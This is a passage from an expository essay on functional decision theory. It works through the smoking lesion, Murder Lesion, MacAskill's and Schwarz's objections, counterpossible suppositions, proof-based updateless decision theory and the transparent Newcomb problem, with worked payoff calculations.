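The $10,000 comes from her 1% chance of survival with the lesion, and the $990,000 comes from her 99% chance without it. Everything cancels except smoking's advantage of p × $1,000, where p is the probability that the node she is setting controls what she does, so she smokes. If p is 20%, smoking is better by $200.

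An agent without the lesion sets the node for P_R and counts smoking as a loss of $1. By the same arithmetic, refraining is better by (1 − p) × $1. So q should be 0, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, though the smoker's choice doesn't depend on q. People with the lesion then smoke and people without it refrain, which produces the correlation that the story started with.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* treats a similar case, Murder Lesion, differently. An agent aims a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while only 10% of the others shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, so an EDT agent values shooting at about −16.7 and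 does not shoot.

Levinstein and Soares say that the story leaves out how the lesion and the decision function combine to produce the act, so an FDT agent can't yet draw her graph. In their version, people have a built-in tendency either to shoot or to hold back, which depends partly on the lesion. With probability y this tendency determines the act, and otherwise the agent does what FDT recommends. Setting the function node to "shoot" then adds (1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y, so she shoots. They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors that no decision theory controls. A different account of how the lesion works could give a different answer.

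Yudkowsky and Soares rely little on the smoking lesion problem, which they call "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon. One reason, which they credit to Ellery Eells, is that the agent has to choose without knowing what she wants. If she could feel the craving, she could condition on it, and her decision to smoke would give her no further evidence about the lesion. EDT's defenders call this the tickle defence.

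The problem is also unfair to EDT, because it gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking wouldn't correlate with the lesion. For her probabilities to be accurate, she has to live among people who decide differently from her without knowing it. Still, the problem shows clearly what G does, because FDT gives different answers in two problems with the same probabilities.

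### When the three rules agree

The three rules agree if, according to G, ACT causes all its correlations with variables other than the function node. Yudkowsky and Soares express the agreement as

E(V | ACT = a) = E(V | do(ACT = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

The first two quantities are equal because the act is evidence only about its own effects. The third equals them because the function node affects the outcome only through the act. When the condition fails, each agent's choice depends on the source of the extra correlation.

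| Why the act and an outcome go together | EDT agent's hypotheticals | CDT agent's hypotheticals | FDT agent's hypotheticals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act causes the outcome | Keep the link | Keep the link | Keep the link |
| Both depend on the decision function | Keep the link | Break the link | Keep the link |
| Some other common cause, or chance | Keep the link | Break the link | Break the link |

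The last two columns differ only in the middle row.

### No method for finding the arrows

A CDT agent can test her graph. In the earlier example, a fisherman sails when his barometer reads high. An investigator who jammed barometers at random would find that the readings affect whether fishermen sail but not whether storms come. Pearl developed this kind of reasoning into a general account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has developed such an account for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They aren't sure that Pearl's framework would work for these kinds at all.

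The usual experiments don't help us find what depends on a function's output, because they don't change that output. If we rewire one calculator so that it shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, the sum is unchanged and the other calculators still show 7336. Similarly, if we force an agent to take two boxes, we change her act but not the output of her function. We can't wait for natural variation either, because the function has only one output on a given input.

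A system's record of outputs gives us indirect evidence of what it computes. If two machines agree on thousands of different sums, it is reasonable to think that both are adding. Likewise, a predictor who has been right about many different people may be modelling how they decide. But she could have the same record if she had only found some outward sign that correlates with their choices.

Abram Demski, who defends FDT, argued in a reply to one of its critics that CDT is in much the same position, since its agents also start with a graph. He doubted that causal arrows are always easier to learn than logical ones. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. If such a robot naively applied existing methods of causal inference, they would tend to produce logical arrows.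 But he conceded that these arrows would be an accident of the method.

### Predictors who use a correlate

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice in Newcomb's problem don't involve the chooser's algorithm. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know what the agent did last time, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. None of these predictors runs or represents the agent's decision function, so on the most natural reading G has no arrow from the function to the prediction, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

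Several people answered that two-boxing is correct in these cases. A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* wrote that you should take one box if the predictor bases her prediction on features your decision controls, and two if she bases it on features your decision doesn't control. MacAskill had anticipated this answer and replied that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

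The nationality example is weaker than it looks, because an agent who knows she is English learns nothing about the box from her choice if the predictor always leaves it empty for the English. An EDT agent would therefore two-box too. The objection works better when the predictor uses something the agent can't observe, such as a personality quirk she doesn't know she has. An EDT agent then takes one box, while an FDT agent treats the quirk like the lesion and takes two. Most of the people who leave rich are one-boxers, and a defender of FDT has to say that they were lucky in their quirk, much as two-boxers say of one-boxers in the original problem.

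Demski had some sympathy with the objection. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like, and treated avoiding this as a further requirement for a theory of logical dependence. He also suggested that there might be a weak arrow even in the nationality case. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why a particular Scottish agent two-boxes. When she imagines taking one box, perhaps she should imagine that tenth of the population doing so as well. Demski thought this might not be enough to change the prediction. With Newcomb's payoffs, though, the arrow only has to raise the chance of a full box by a little over 0.1 percentage points to make one-boxing the better choice. If a weak arrow can change the choice, FDT needs a rule for when to draw one, and Demski doesn't give any.

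MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations jump arbitrarily. Suppose some physical process makes people one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT agents treat it as a lesion and two-box. Now suppose someone looks at the process, works out from it who will one-box, and fills the boxes accordingly. This observer looks like a predictor. Between these two cases we can imagine a series of increasingly sophisticated observers, and somewhere along it FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing.

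Demski and the MIRI employee replied that any rule that picks the best option has such jumps. If you are choosing between two hotels and the price of one gradually rises, at some point you switch to the other. The reply is good if the difference between f₁ and f₂ grows gradually along the series, because the two options are then almost equally good when the agent switches. But if each observer either gets an arrow or doesn't, the value of one-boxing itself may jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the hotel comparison doesn't cover that case.

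### Which processes compute the function

MacAskill's deeper objection is that no fact settles which physical processes compute a given function. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. This machine computes the negative of the answer if the sign means what it means to us, but it computes the same function as ours in a different notation if foreigners use the sign for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that which algorithm they run depends on how we choose to interpret them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so FDT's recommendations would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

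One commenter answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate the states of one into those of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. If the agent's simulation outputs "une boîte" when she outputs "one box", she can still compare the case where both outputs mean one box with the case where both mean two. This seems right as far as it goes, because the arrows in G stand for dependence, which doesn't require identical outputs. Like the scribe's note, the foreign display would change if the sum were different, whatever we take the minus sign to mean.

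But translations are easy to find. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to computational states, and a complicated process has a great many such mappings. MacAskill's example is the American economy. If part of it happened to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, she would have to draw an arrow to it and imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes. Demski agreed that a successful account mustn't have this result, but replied that other people need such an account too. Anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations occur in a brain, for example, already assumes that there is a fact about which computations occur there. FDT may not be alone in needing an account, but an agent using it still needs a way to determine which arrows to draw.

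### Policies as mechanism variables

Later work has made the graphs more systematic. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli give each ordinary variable in a causal graph an extra parent, its mechanism variable, whose value determines how the ordinary variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism variable for the agent's act, which we can call RULE, is her decision rule. In problems with a single decision, that rule is her whole policy.

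In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from RULE to the act and to the mechanism behind the prediction, and from that mechanism to the prediction itself. The act and the prediction together determine the payoff. The graph no longer needs a separate "predisposition" node to explain why the act and the prediction match. MacDermott and colleagues have an FDT agent intervene on RULE, choosing the rule d that maximizes

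E(V | do(RULE = d))

in a graph whose arrows include logical ones. This simplifies the 2017 equation, which sets the function's output only for the observation the agent has actually made. They acknowledge the difference and treat FDT as selecting the whole rule.

Whether an arrow joins the policies of two twins depends on what it means to intervene on a policy. Suppose a computer compiles the same source code into a policy for each twin. Intervening on one twin's policy could mean changing the physical result of compiling her copy, which doesn't affect the other twin. This gives the CDT agent's graph, where the shared code is a common cause of both policies. Or it could mean changing how the code compiles everywhere, which gives the FDT agent's graph, where a logical arrow joins the two policies.

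An experimenter could in principle discover the CDT agent's graph by assigning acts at random to similar agents and seeing what each act causes, provided that no predictor can foresee the assignment. She could assign whole policies at random in the same way, which would reveal a physical arrow from policy to prediction. But she can't make a piece of code compile differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could find out what would follow from such a change. Their notation shows which variable to set, but they take the logical arrows as given, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

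They also suggest a way around the problem, which is to condition on the policy instead of intervening on it:

E(V | RULE = d)

An agent who does this needs to know only how policies correlate with outcomes, which she can learn by watching similar agents. MacDermott and colleagues think the results seem to differ from FDT's only in problems that philosophers already regard as doubtful, such as the smoking lesion, and that the rule is probably an adequate substitute. But the rule brings back EDT's trouble with zero probabilities, since an agent who is certain which policy she follows gives the others probability zero and so can't evaluate them.

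## Supposing an output the function does not have

An FDT agent has to suppose, for every option she rejects, that her decision function has an output it could not have had. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. "If 6288 + 1048 had been 3159" is a counterpossible, and so is "if FDT had recommended two boxes", given that FDT recommends one. "If the calculator had been green" is an ordinary counterfactual, because the calculator could have been green.

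David Lewis proposed evaluating an ordinary counterfactual by looking at the closest possible world in which its supposition holds. No possible world exists in which 6288 + 1048 equals 3159, so there is no such world to look at. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible suppositions, the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

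### The *true* operator

Before they arrive at equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares write down the definition they would have liked. It uses an operator called *true*, which takes a logical sentence and updates P to represent the scenario in which that sentence holds. They illustrate it with two famous conjectures about prime numbers. P(RIEMANN | true(¬TPC)) would be the probability that the Riemann hypothesis holds on the supposition that the twin prime conjecture is false. With this operator, FDT becomes:

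FDT\*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

FDT\* takes no graph. The agent would supply her probabilities and a sentence about her own function, and the operator would have to determine everything else that changes, for any sentence, including those she can prove false.

Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to define the *true* operator, and the obvious definitions fail. If *true* added the sentence to the agent's beliefs and derived the logical consequences, a false mathematical sentence would imply every sentence. If it conditioned on the sentence, it would divide by zero whenever the agent was certain the sentence was false.

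Equation (4) avoids the problem by taking the dependency graph G as an input, so that the agent can use *do* instead. Somebody therefore has to determine what depends on the function's output before the agent starts, whereas in FDT\* the theory itself would have to determine this.

### One sum and two calculators

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains how *do* works. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables it depends on. To set a variable, we delete its equation and replace the variable with the chosen constant in all the other equations. Sjölander applies this to causes, but we can do the same with arithmetic.

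Suppose two calculators, in Paris and Tokyo, are adding 6288 and 1048. Each works 99% of the time and otherwise shows 0. A scribe copies down the Paris display.

SUM := 7336 (the value of 6288 + 1048)

DOUBLE := 2 × SUM

PARIS := SUM if the Paris calculator works, otherwise 0

TOKYO := SUM if the Tokyo calculator works, otherwise 0

NOTE := PARIS

NEXT := 7337 (the value of 6288 + 1049)

Now we delete the equation for SUM and put 3159 in its place.

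| Variable | Before | After do(SUM = 3159) |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | 7336 | 3159 |
| DOUBLE | 14672 | 6318 |
| PARIS | 7336 (99%) or 0 (1%) | 3159 (99%) or 0 (1%) |
| TOKYO | 7336 (99%) or 0 (1%) | 3159 (99%) or 0 (1%) |
| NOTE | Same as PARIS | Same as PARIS |
| NEXT | 7337 | 7337 |

The two displays change together, which is what an FDT agent needs. NEXT keeps its value because its equation doesn't include SUM. In this copy of the model, 6288 + 1048 is 3159 and 6288 + 1049 is 7337. This is absurd as arithmetic, but it gives a definite answer about the displays.

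If we set SUM to 7336, its actual value, nothing changes. Sjölander uses the name consistency for this property, that setting a variable to the value it already had leaves every other variable alone. So when the agent supposes the output her function really has, she supposes nothing impossible.

Other equations fit the same numbers. A child who counts upwards would write NEXT := SUM + 1, so setting SUM to 3159 changes NEXT to 3160. A child who counts downwards would write SUM := NEXT − 1. Setting SUM deletes that equation, so NEXT stays at 7337. All these equations are true of the actual numbers, and we can't choose among them by arithmetic alone.

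The effect of setting SUM also depends on how detailed the model is. A real calculator adds the digits column by column and carries, rather than looking up SUM. If the equation for PARIS uses these column sums instead of SUM, setting SUM has no effect on the display. We could make the display show 7335 by setting 8 + 8 to 15, but that would also make every other sum that uses 8 + 8 wrong.

An agent's decision results from many small steps. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the world-model has to be coarse enough to represent the whole algorithm as a single node, and that it has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. They had no general method for meeting either requirement.

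*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post about FDT's impossible suppositions, lists five things that "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336" might mean. For example, addition might work normally except on this one pair of numbers, which is close to what the table shows. The numeral 1048 might name a different number. Or the claim might be literal, in which case we can subtract the same amounts from both sides until we reach 0 ≠ 0. "If FDT recommended two boxes" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the function differs only on this one input, that it follows another procedure throughout, or that "FDT" names something else. Equation (4) doesn't specify which reading to use, so whoever draws G has to choose one.

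### Conditioning on the output

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention another way to formalize *true*, which some functional decision theorists hope will work. The agent would condition on the function's output instead of setting it:

FDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | FDT(P̲, x̲) = a)

This is an evidential version of FDT, and it is attractive because it needs no graph. The agent's own uncertainty determines which calculations are related. Suppose a child hasn't yet worked out 6288 + 1048. She is 90% sure that the answer is 7336, and gives the other 10% to 7326, the answer she would get if nothing carried from the ones column to the tens. If she conditions on 7326, she will also expect 6288 + 1049 to be 7327 instead of 7337, since the same carry is involved.

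But once she has done the sum and is certain of the answer, 7326 has probability zero and she can no longer condition on it. An FDT agent is in this position as soon as she works out what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, which is why they require G as an input. Even while the agent is uncertain, conditioning keeps accidental correlations, as it does for EDT.

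### A different function instead of a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?" instead of "what if my function had a different output?" This seems to avoid counterpossibles, because she could have run a different function. Her real function, d, goes through a list of other functions f₁, f₂ and so on, and works out how much utility she would get by running each one in place of d. She then does what the best of them would do.

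In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has predicted the output of d. If the agent imagines running f₁ while that prediction stays the same, the chance of a full box is the same for every function on her list, so a function that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more than one that takes only one. To make the prediction depend on which function she considers, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f₁. She therefore needs to know how the predictions would change if d had an output it doesn't have, which is the question she was trying to avoid.

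Wolfgang Schwarz, the philosopher who refereed the paper and wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a similar way out. In his version, the agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this decision problem". Whether she is that kind of agent is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A. Those agents might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why this should matter. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold fixed the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT without explaining why.

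His proposal works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the agent beforehand, because a different kind of agent would have led to a different prediction. The argument against FDT′ does not cover this case, because it assumes the prediction is about d no matter which function the agent runs.

The argument is much better in the psychological twin case, where a change in the agent's disposition wouldn't cause a change in her twin's, so she defects. She could suppose that she and her twin are both cooperators, but then she needs a rule for whom to include in the supposition, which is the same problem as deciding how to draw G.

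Schwarz wouldn't mind this result, because he thinks defecting against a twin is rational. He also gives a case in which the wider supposition seems to do harm. A woman knows that having a child would make her miserable, and has reason to think her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist. She would much rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends having the child. If she supposed only that she herself was disposed not to have children, she would hold her father's choice fixed and could remain childless.

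### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz accepts that the supposition in FDT is a counterpossible, but objects that we have no good model of how to make such a supposition. He raises three specific worries.

He begins with how mathematicians suppose false things. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such a proof, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows mathematically from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an FDT agent supposes in this way that FDT recommends two boxes when it doesn't, everything would be true on that supposition. Box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square, so she couldn't compare her options.

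Graph surgery avoids this conclusion because the agent never derives consequences from the sentence she supposes. From 6288 + 1048 = 3159, a mathematician could infer that 7336 = 3159, subtract to get 4177 = 0, divide to get 1 = 0, and then prove that any two numbers are equal. In the network above, we only replaced SUM in the equations that mention it. Schwarz's argument therefore defeats a *true* operator that works by deduction, but not equation (4). The drawback is that "what would follow" is now defined by G and no longer has its ordinary mathematical meaning.

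Schwarz's next worry is that the revised probability function is incoherent. It should presumably still give probability 1 to elementary facts such as the axioms of arithmetic, since an agent who is unsure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. But those axioms entail that the supposed output is wrong, and a coherent probability function gives probability 1 to everything that follows from claims with probability 1. Schwarz adds that this undermines the paper's appeal to Joyce's representation theorem, which assumes coherence.

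Surgery partly succeeds here, because it gives a coherent probability distribution over the values of variables. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the general formula, in which the probability of a combination of values after an intervention is the product of each remaining variable's probability given its parents. Combinations that conflict with the intervention get zero, and the probabilities always sum to one. In the example, there is a 98.01% chance that both calculators work and show 3159, a 1.98% chance that exactly one does, and a 0.01% chance that neither does.

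But suppose we add a variable AXIOMS for whether the axioms of arithmetic are true. It isn't downstream of SUM, so it keeps its probability of 1. In the altered copy, the agent is certain of the axioms and also certain that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. *Do* treats AXIOMS and SUM only as labels with numbers attached, so it has no way to detect the contradiction. This is harmless if the agent only recomputes along the arrows, but Schwarz is still right that the agent's probabilities are no longer consistent with logic.

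The remaining worry is about the function's outputs on other inputs. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event went differently at a particular time. But a claim about a function covers all times and places, and Schwarz says we have no good model for supposing such general claims, even when they are possible. Suppose FDT outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. If the agent supposes that it outputs A for the first, does it still output B′ for the second? If it doesn't, she may choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

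A small calculation shows how much the agent could lose this way. Today she faces two boxes, but a coin toss has decided whether box B is full. Tomorrow she will face the real Newcomb's problem. Each day has its own function node.

| | Today's node doesn't affect tomorrow's, which is set to "one box" | Tomorrow's node copies today's |
|---|---|---|
| One box today | $500,000 + $990,000 = $1,490,000 | $500,000 + $990,000 = $1,490,000 |
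| Two boxes today | $501,000 + $990,000 = $1,491,000 | $501,000 + $11,000 = $512,000 |

If there is no arrow between the nodes, she takes both boxes today and gains $1,000. If there is an arrow, she gives up the $1,000 because one-boxing is a good idea tomorrow, which is the result Schwarz feared.

An agent using equation (4) holds her other outputs fixed unless G has an arrow to them. This rule answers the question for any particular graph, and she followed it for dry weather in the umbrella example. But it doesn't determine when such an arrow belongs in the graph. The two problems here are easy to tell apart, but if tomorrow's problem differed from today's only in having $1,001 in box A, it would be strange to suppose that the function's output changed on one and not the other.

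### Whether the difficulty is technical

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent doesn't have to evaluate every counterpossible, only narrow questions such as how a prediction of her action would change if her function had a different output. People already answer such questions quite well when they notice that someone is predicting them, so workable heuristics must exist, even if nobody has written them down as a theory.

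The comparison with mathematicians covers only part of the problem. They don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may know that her function outputs "one box" and still have to suppose that it doesn't. The point about narrow questions is better, because we needed only a few arrows to find out what the two calculators would show, not a general theory of impossible arithmetic.

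In the exchange MIRI published, Soares says that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. By writing code that compares options, a programmer makes it contradictory for the program to output a bad one. On Soares's view, decision theories differ only in which impossibilities they have an agent imagine, and CDT has it imagine the wrong ones, such as escaping from a Death who predicts perfectly.

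Schwarz denies that a causal decision theorist has to imagine anything impossible. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we naturally imagine that her decision function outputs "one box" too. Soares can reply that in a deterministic world, a full description of the agent already rules out every act but one. That is true, but she could have been a different agent or had a different past. No change to her history would make a fixed function give a different output for the same input.

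Soares had been less confident three years earlier. He and Fallenstein wondered which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if it produced an output other than its actual one, and how that would affect other algorithms. They wrote that it wasn't clear whether these questions are meaningful, or whether any satisfactory method of answering them exists.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to do without the graph, which they call proof-based updateless decision theory. It uses two programs. A() is the agent's algorithm and returns a policy, and E() is a complete description of the environment, including the agent, and returns an outcome. The procedure is short:

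1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome o and go through the policies π one at a time.
3. If the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if A() = π, then E() = o", return π.
4. If they prove no such sentence for any policy, go on to the next outcome.
5. If the list runs out, return the first policy in alphabetical order.

In their example, a blackmailer has the agent's source code and will release a damaging computer virus only if he is sure that the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. In millions of dollars, the outcomes are 0 if he doesn't release it, −100 if he does and the agent pays, and −150 if he does and the agent refuses. The search starts with 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because he blackmails agents who pay, but it does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the copy of A() that he studies would also refuse. The procedure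 therefore returns "refuse". No one has to draw an arrow from the agent to the copy, because the proof is about E(), which contains the copy.

However, "if A() = π, then E() = o" is also true whenever A() isn't π, whatever o is. For example, an agent might always output "low" in an environment where "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The axioms prove that this agent doesn't output "medium", so they also prove that if it does, the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may then name "medium" as the best policy, although "high" is better. This is Schwarz's worry about falsehoods in a working algorithm.

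Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argue that the failure disappears when the agent is the procedure itself. Suppose the axioms proved that the procedure doesn't return π. They would also prove that π leads to the best outcome, so the procedure would return π, and the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, no such proof exists, and the procedure reliably returns the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. But this argument doesn't help the procedure evaluate other agents, and it doesn't explain what it means for the agent that always outputs "low" to choose "high".

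The procedure also requires an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever halt, because it has to check whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition of good choice. Another limit is that the procedure looks for outcomes that are guaranteed, and where chance plays a part there may be no such outcome to prove. To maximize expected utility instead, the agent would have to condition on A() = π, which brings back the problem of conditioning on events with probability zero.

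Predicting well can even hurt the agent. In a game from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A person who has heard that the agent predicts well writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

### A logical *do* operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, an online post, keeps the graph but changes the operation performed on it. To set a node, the agent forgets the values of everything downstream of it, cuts its incoming links, and then conditions on the node having the chosen value. Forgetting makes no difference when the links are physical causes, because everything downstream of an act is still in the future when the agent chooses. It can matter when the links are logical, because the agent may already have observed something downstream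 of her own function.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues someone stranded in a desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. In the post, the rescue is worth 1,000 and paying is a loss of 1. Whether he is in town depends on whether his algorithm pays, but he already knows he is in town when he decides. If he forgets this, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 0, but if he keeps the knowledge, refusing looks better by 1.

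The post also considers forgetting without cutting the incoming links, which gives a version of EDT. The two versions lead to different choices in a case it calls logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. If she leaves the incoming links in place, burning the $10 is evidence that she will live, so she burns it, whereas if she cuts them, she keeps it. The post does not settle which version is right, and it acknowledges that an agent may never be able to get into this situation.

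*Operationalizing FDT* proposes constructing the graph by checking which logical facts are independent of each other once others are known. The agent could work this out from her own probabilities if she is still uncertain about the facts. If she already knows them, she has to return to an earlier state of belief. Her world-model could be a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time, in which case she could go back to an earlier time step. The post gives no specific method for a general agent to forget a logical fact while remembering how it relates to others.

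Another suggestion is to count two facts as related if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving them separately. This works even for facts she already knows. A proof that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 shares most of its steps with a proof that 6288 + 1049 is 7337, so this test would connect SUM and NEXT. But it doesn't determine which way the arrow should go, and the table of sums above depends on the arrow's direction.

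The post says that different graphs can have the same pattern of independence, but that a rich enough set of facts should settle most cases. In its best version of the procedure, the agent guesses the arrows intuitively, then revises them until the independence relations fit. The post says a proper formalization would remove the guess.

### Avoiding the impossible supposition

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to make use of the explosion of consequences. If FDT recommends one box, then everything is provable in a world where it recommends two, including falsehoods such as 0 = 1 that are not provable in a world where it recommends one. An agent who could detect these "contaminated" worlds could rule them out and be left with the action FDT recommends.

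The post calls the idea speculative and says it probably won't work. Nobody has written FDT as a formal system with axioms, and failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that there isn't one. An FDT agent also has to compare how well each option turns out before choosing, so she needs a value even for the options she rejects. If she first throws out every impossible world, only one option remains and she has nothing to compare it with. The test could confirm an answer that the function had already reached in some other way, but it couldn't replace the comparison.

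*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead has agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent has one probability distribution over whole universes that include her. Her prior gives more probability to universes with short descriptions, and a universe in which two agents run similar programs is shorter to describe than one in which their programs have nothing in common. So she starts out expecting similar agents to act alike, and treats her own choice as evidence about theirs. She cooperates with an exact copy of herself without needing a function node, a logical arrow or an impossible supposition.

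Meulemans and colleagues openly say that this agent follows EDT, and argue that evidential reasoning is rational for an agent who is part of the world she models. A supporter of FDT will notice that this brings back EDT's problems with accidental correlations and with options the agent is nearly certain not to take.

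## Whether the agent uses its prior or its updated credences

Unlike CDT and EDT agents, an FDT agent uses an observation only to choose which function node to set, and does not update P. This made no difference in the umbrella example, but it can when a predictor decides what to show the agent by predicting how she would respond.

### Two transparent boxes

Gary Drescher described a problem of this kind in 2006. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind if it saw that both boxes were full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

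CDT and EDT agents both condition on seeing that box B is full. They compare $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both, so they take both. A predictor who knows this leaves box B empty, so these agents rarely see it full.

The FDT agent's world-model has two function nodes, one for her output on seeing box B full (the full node) and one for her output on seeing it empty (the empty node). Only the full node has an arrow to the prediction, because the predictor considers only how she would respond to seeing box B full. The prediction determines what is in box B, and therefore which node controls her act. Let q be the probability she gives to taking both boxes if box B is empty.

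| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full node set to "one box" | Box B full: $1,000,000 | Box B empty: q × $1,000 |
| Full node set to "two boxes" | Box B empty: q × $1,000 | Box B full: $1,001,000 |

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is better whatever q is. q should be 1, because the empty node affects only what she does when box B is empty, and then taking the $1,000 is better than leaving it. With q at 1, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. By the same arithmetic, she takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.025%.

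So she leaves the $1,000, although she can see both it and the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that box B is probably empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she reasons that her current thoughts are the procedure she runs on seeing a full box, and that this procedure may or may not be controlling her body. If it returned "two boxes", the predictor would probably have shown her an empty box, and the procedure she runs on seeing an empty box would control her body instead.

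Yudkowsky and Soares argue that taking only one transparent box is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In their version, the driver provides a rescue worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 in town. The predictor likewise provides $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people choose differently because they vividly imagine money in one story and death in the other, or because of the thought of betraying a rescuer.

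Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the recommendation to take only one transparent box insane. He points out that anyone already looking at the million does better by following CDT. FDT agents do better only if we also count their greater chance of finding the box full. Which theory does better therefore depends on whether we compare the agents' prospects before or after the prediction.

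### The order of setting and conditioning

Just before their calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares include OBS = full in the expectation that the agent maximizes. In equation (3), the same notation means that a CDT agent conditions on what she sees. But if an FDT agent conditioned on the full box as her last step, it would be full in both hypotheticals, whereas their sums include cases in which it is empty. They also say that she doesn't respond to observations by conditioning. OBS = full seems to be either a leftover from equation (3) or a reminder of which node she is setting.

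The notation matters because an agent could combine the two operations in different orders. Yudkowsky and Soares work out only the case in which the agent sets the node and leaves P alone, and in that case she takes one box. The figures for the other orders follow from the same model but don't appear in their paper.

Suppose she sets the node and then conditions on the full box. In the copy where the full node is "one box", she gets $1,000,000. In the copy where it is "two boxes", box B is full only 1% of the time, but conditioning discards the other 99% of cases, so she gets $1,001,000. She therefore takes both boxes. If the predictor is perfect, a full box has probability zero in the second copy, so two-boxing has no defined value.

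Now suppose she conditions on the full box and then sets the node. Pearl uses this order for counterfactuals about a particular case: update your beliefs about the background conditions, change the variable, and recompute what lies downstream. Here the background condition is whether the predictor is right this time. Let k be the agent's prior probability that the full node's value is "one box". Box B is full if she is a one-boxer and the predictor is right, or if she is a two-boxer and the predictor is wrong. Once she has seen it full, the probability that the predictor is right is

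r = 0.99k / (0.99k + 0.01(1 − k))

She then sets the node and recomputes the prediction, using r in place of 0.99. With q = 1, the options are worth:

One box: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000

Two boxes: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000

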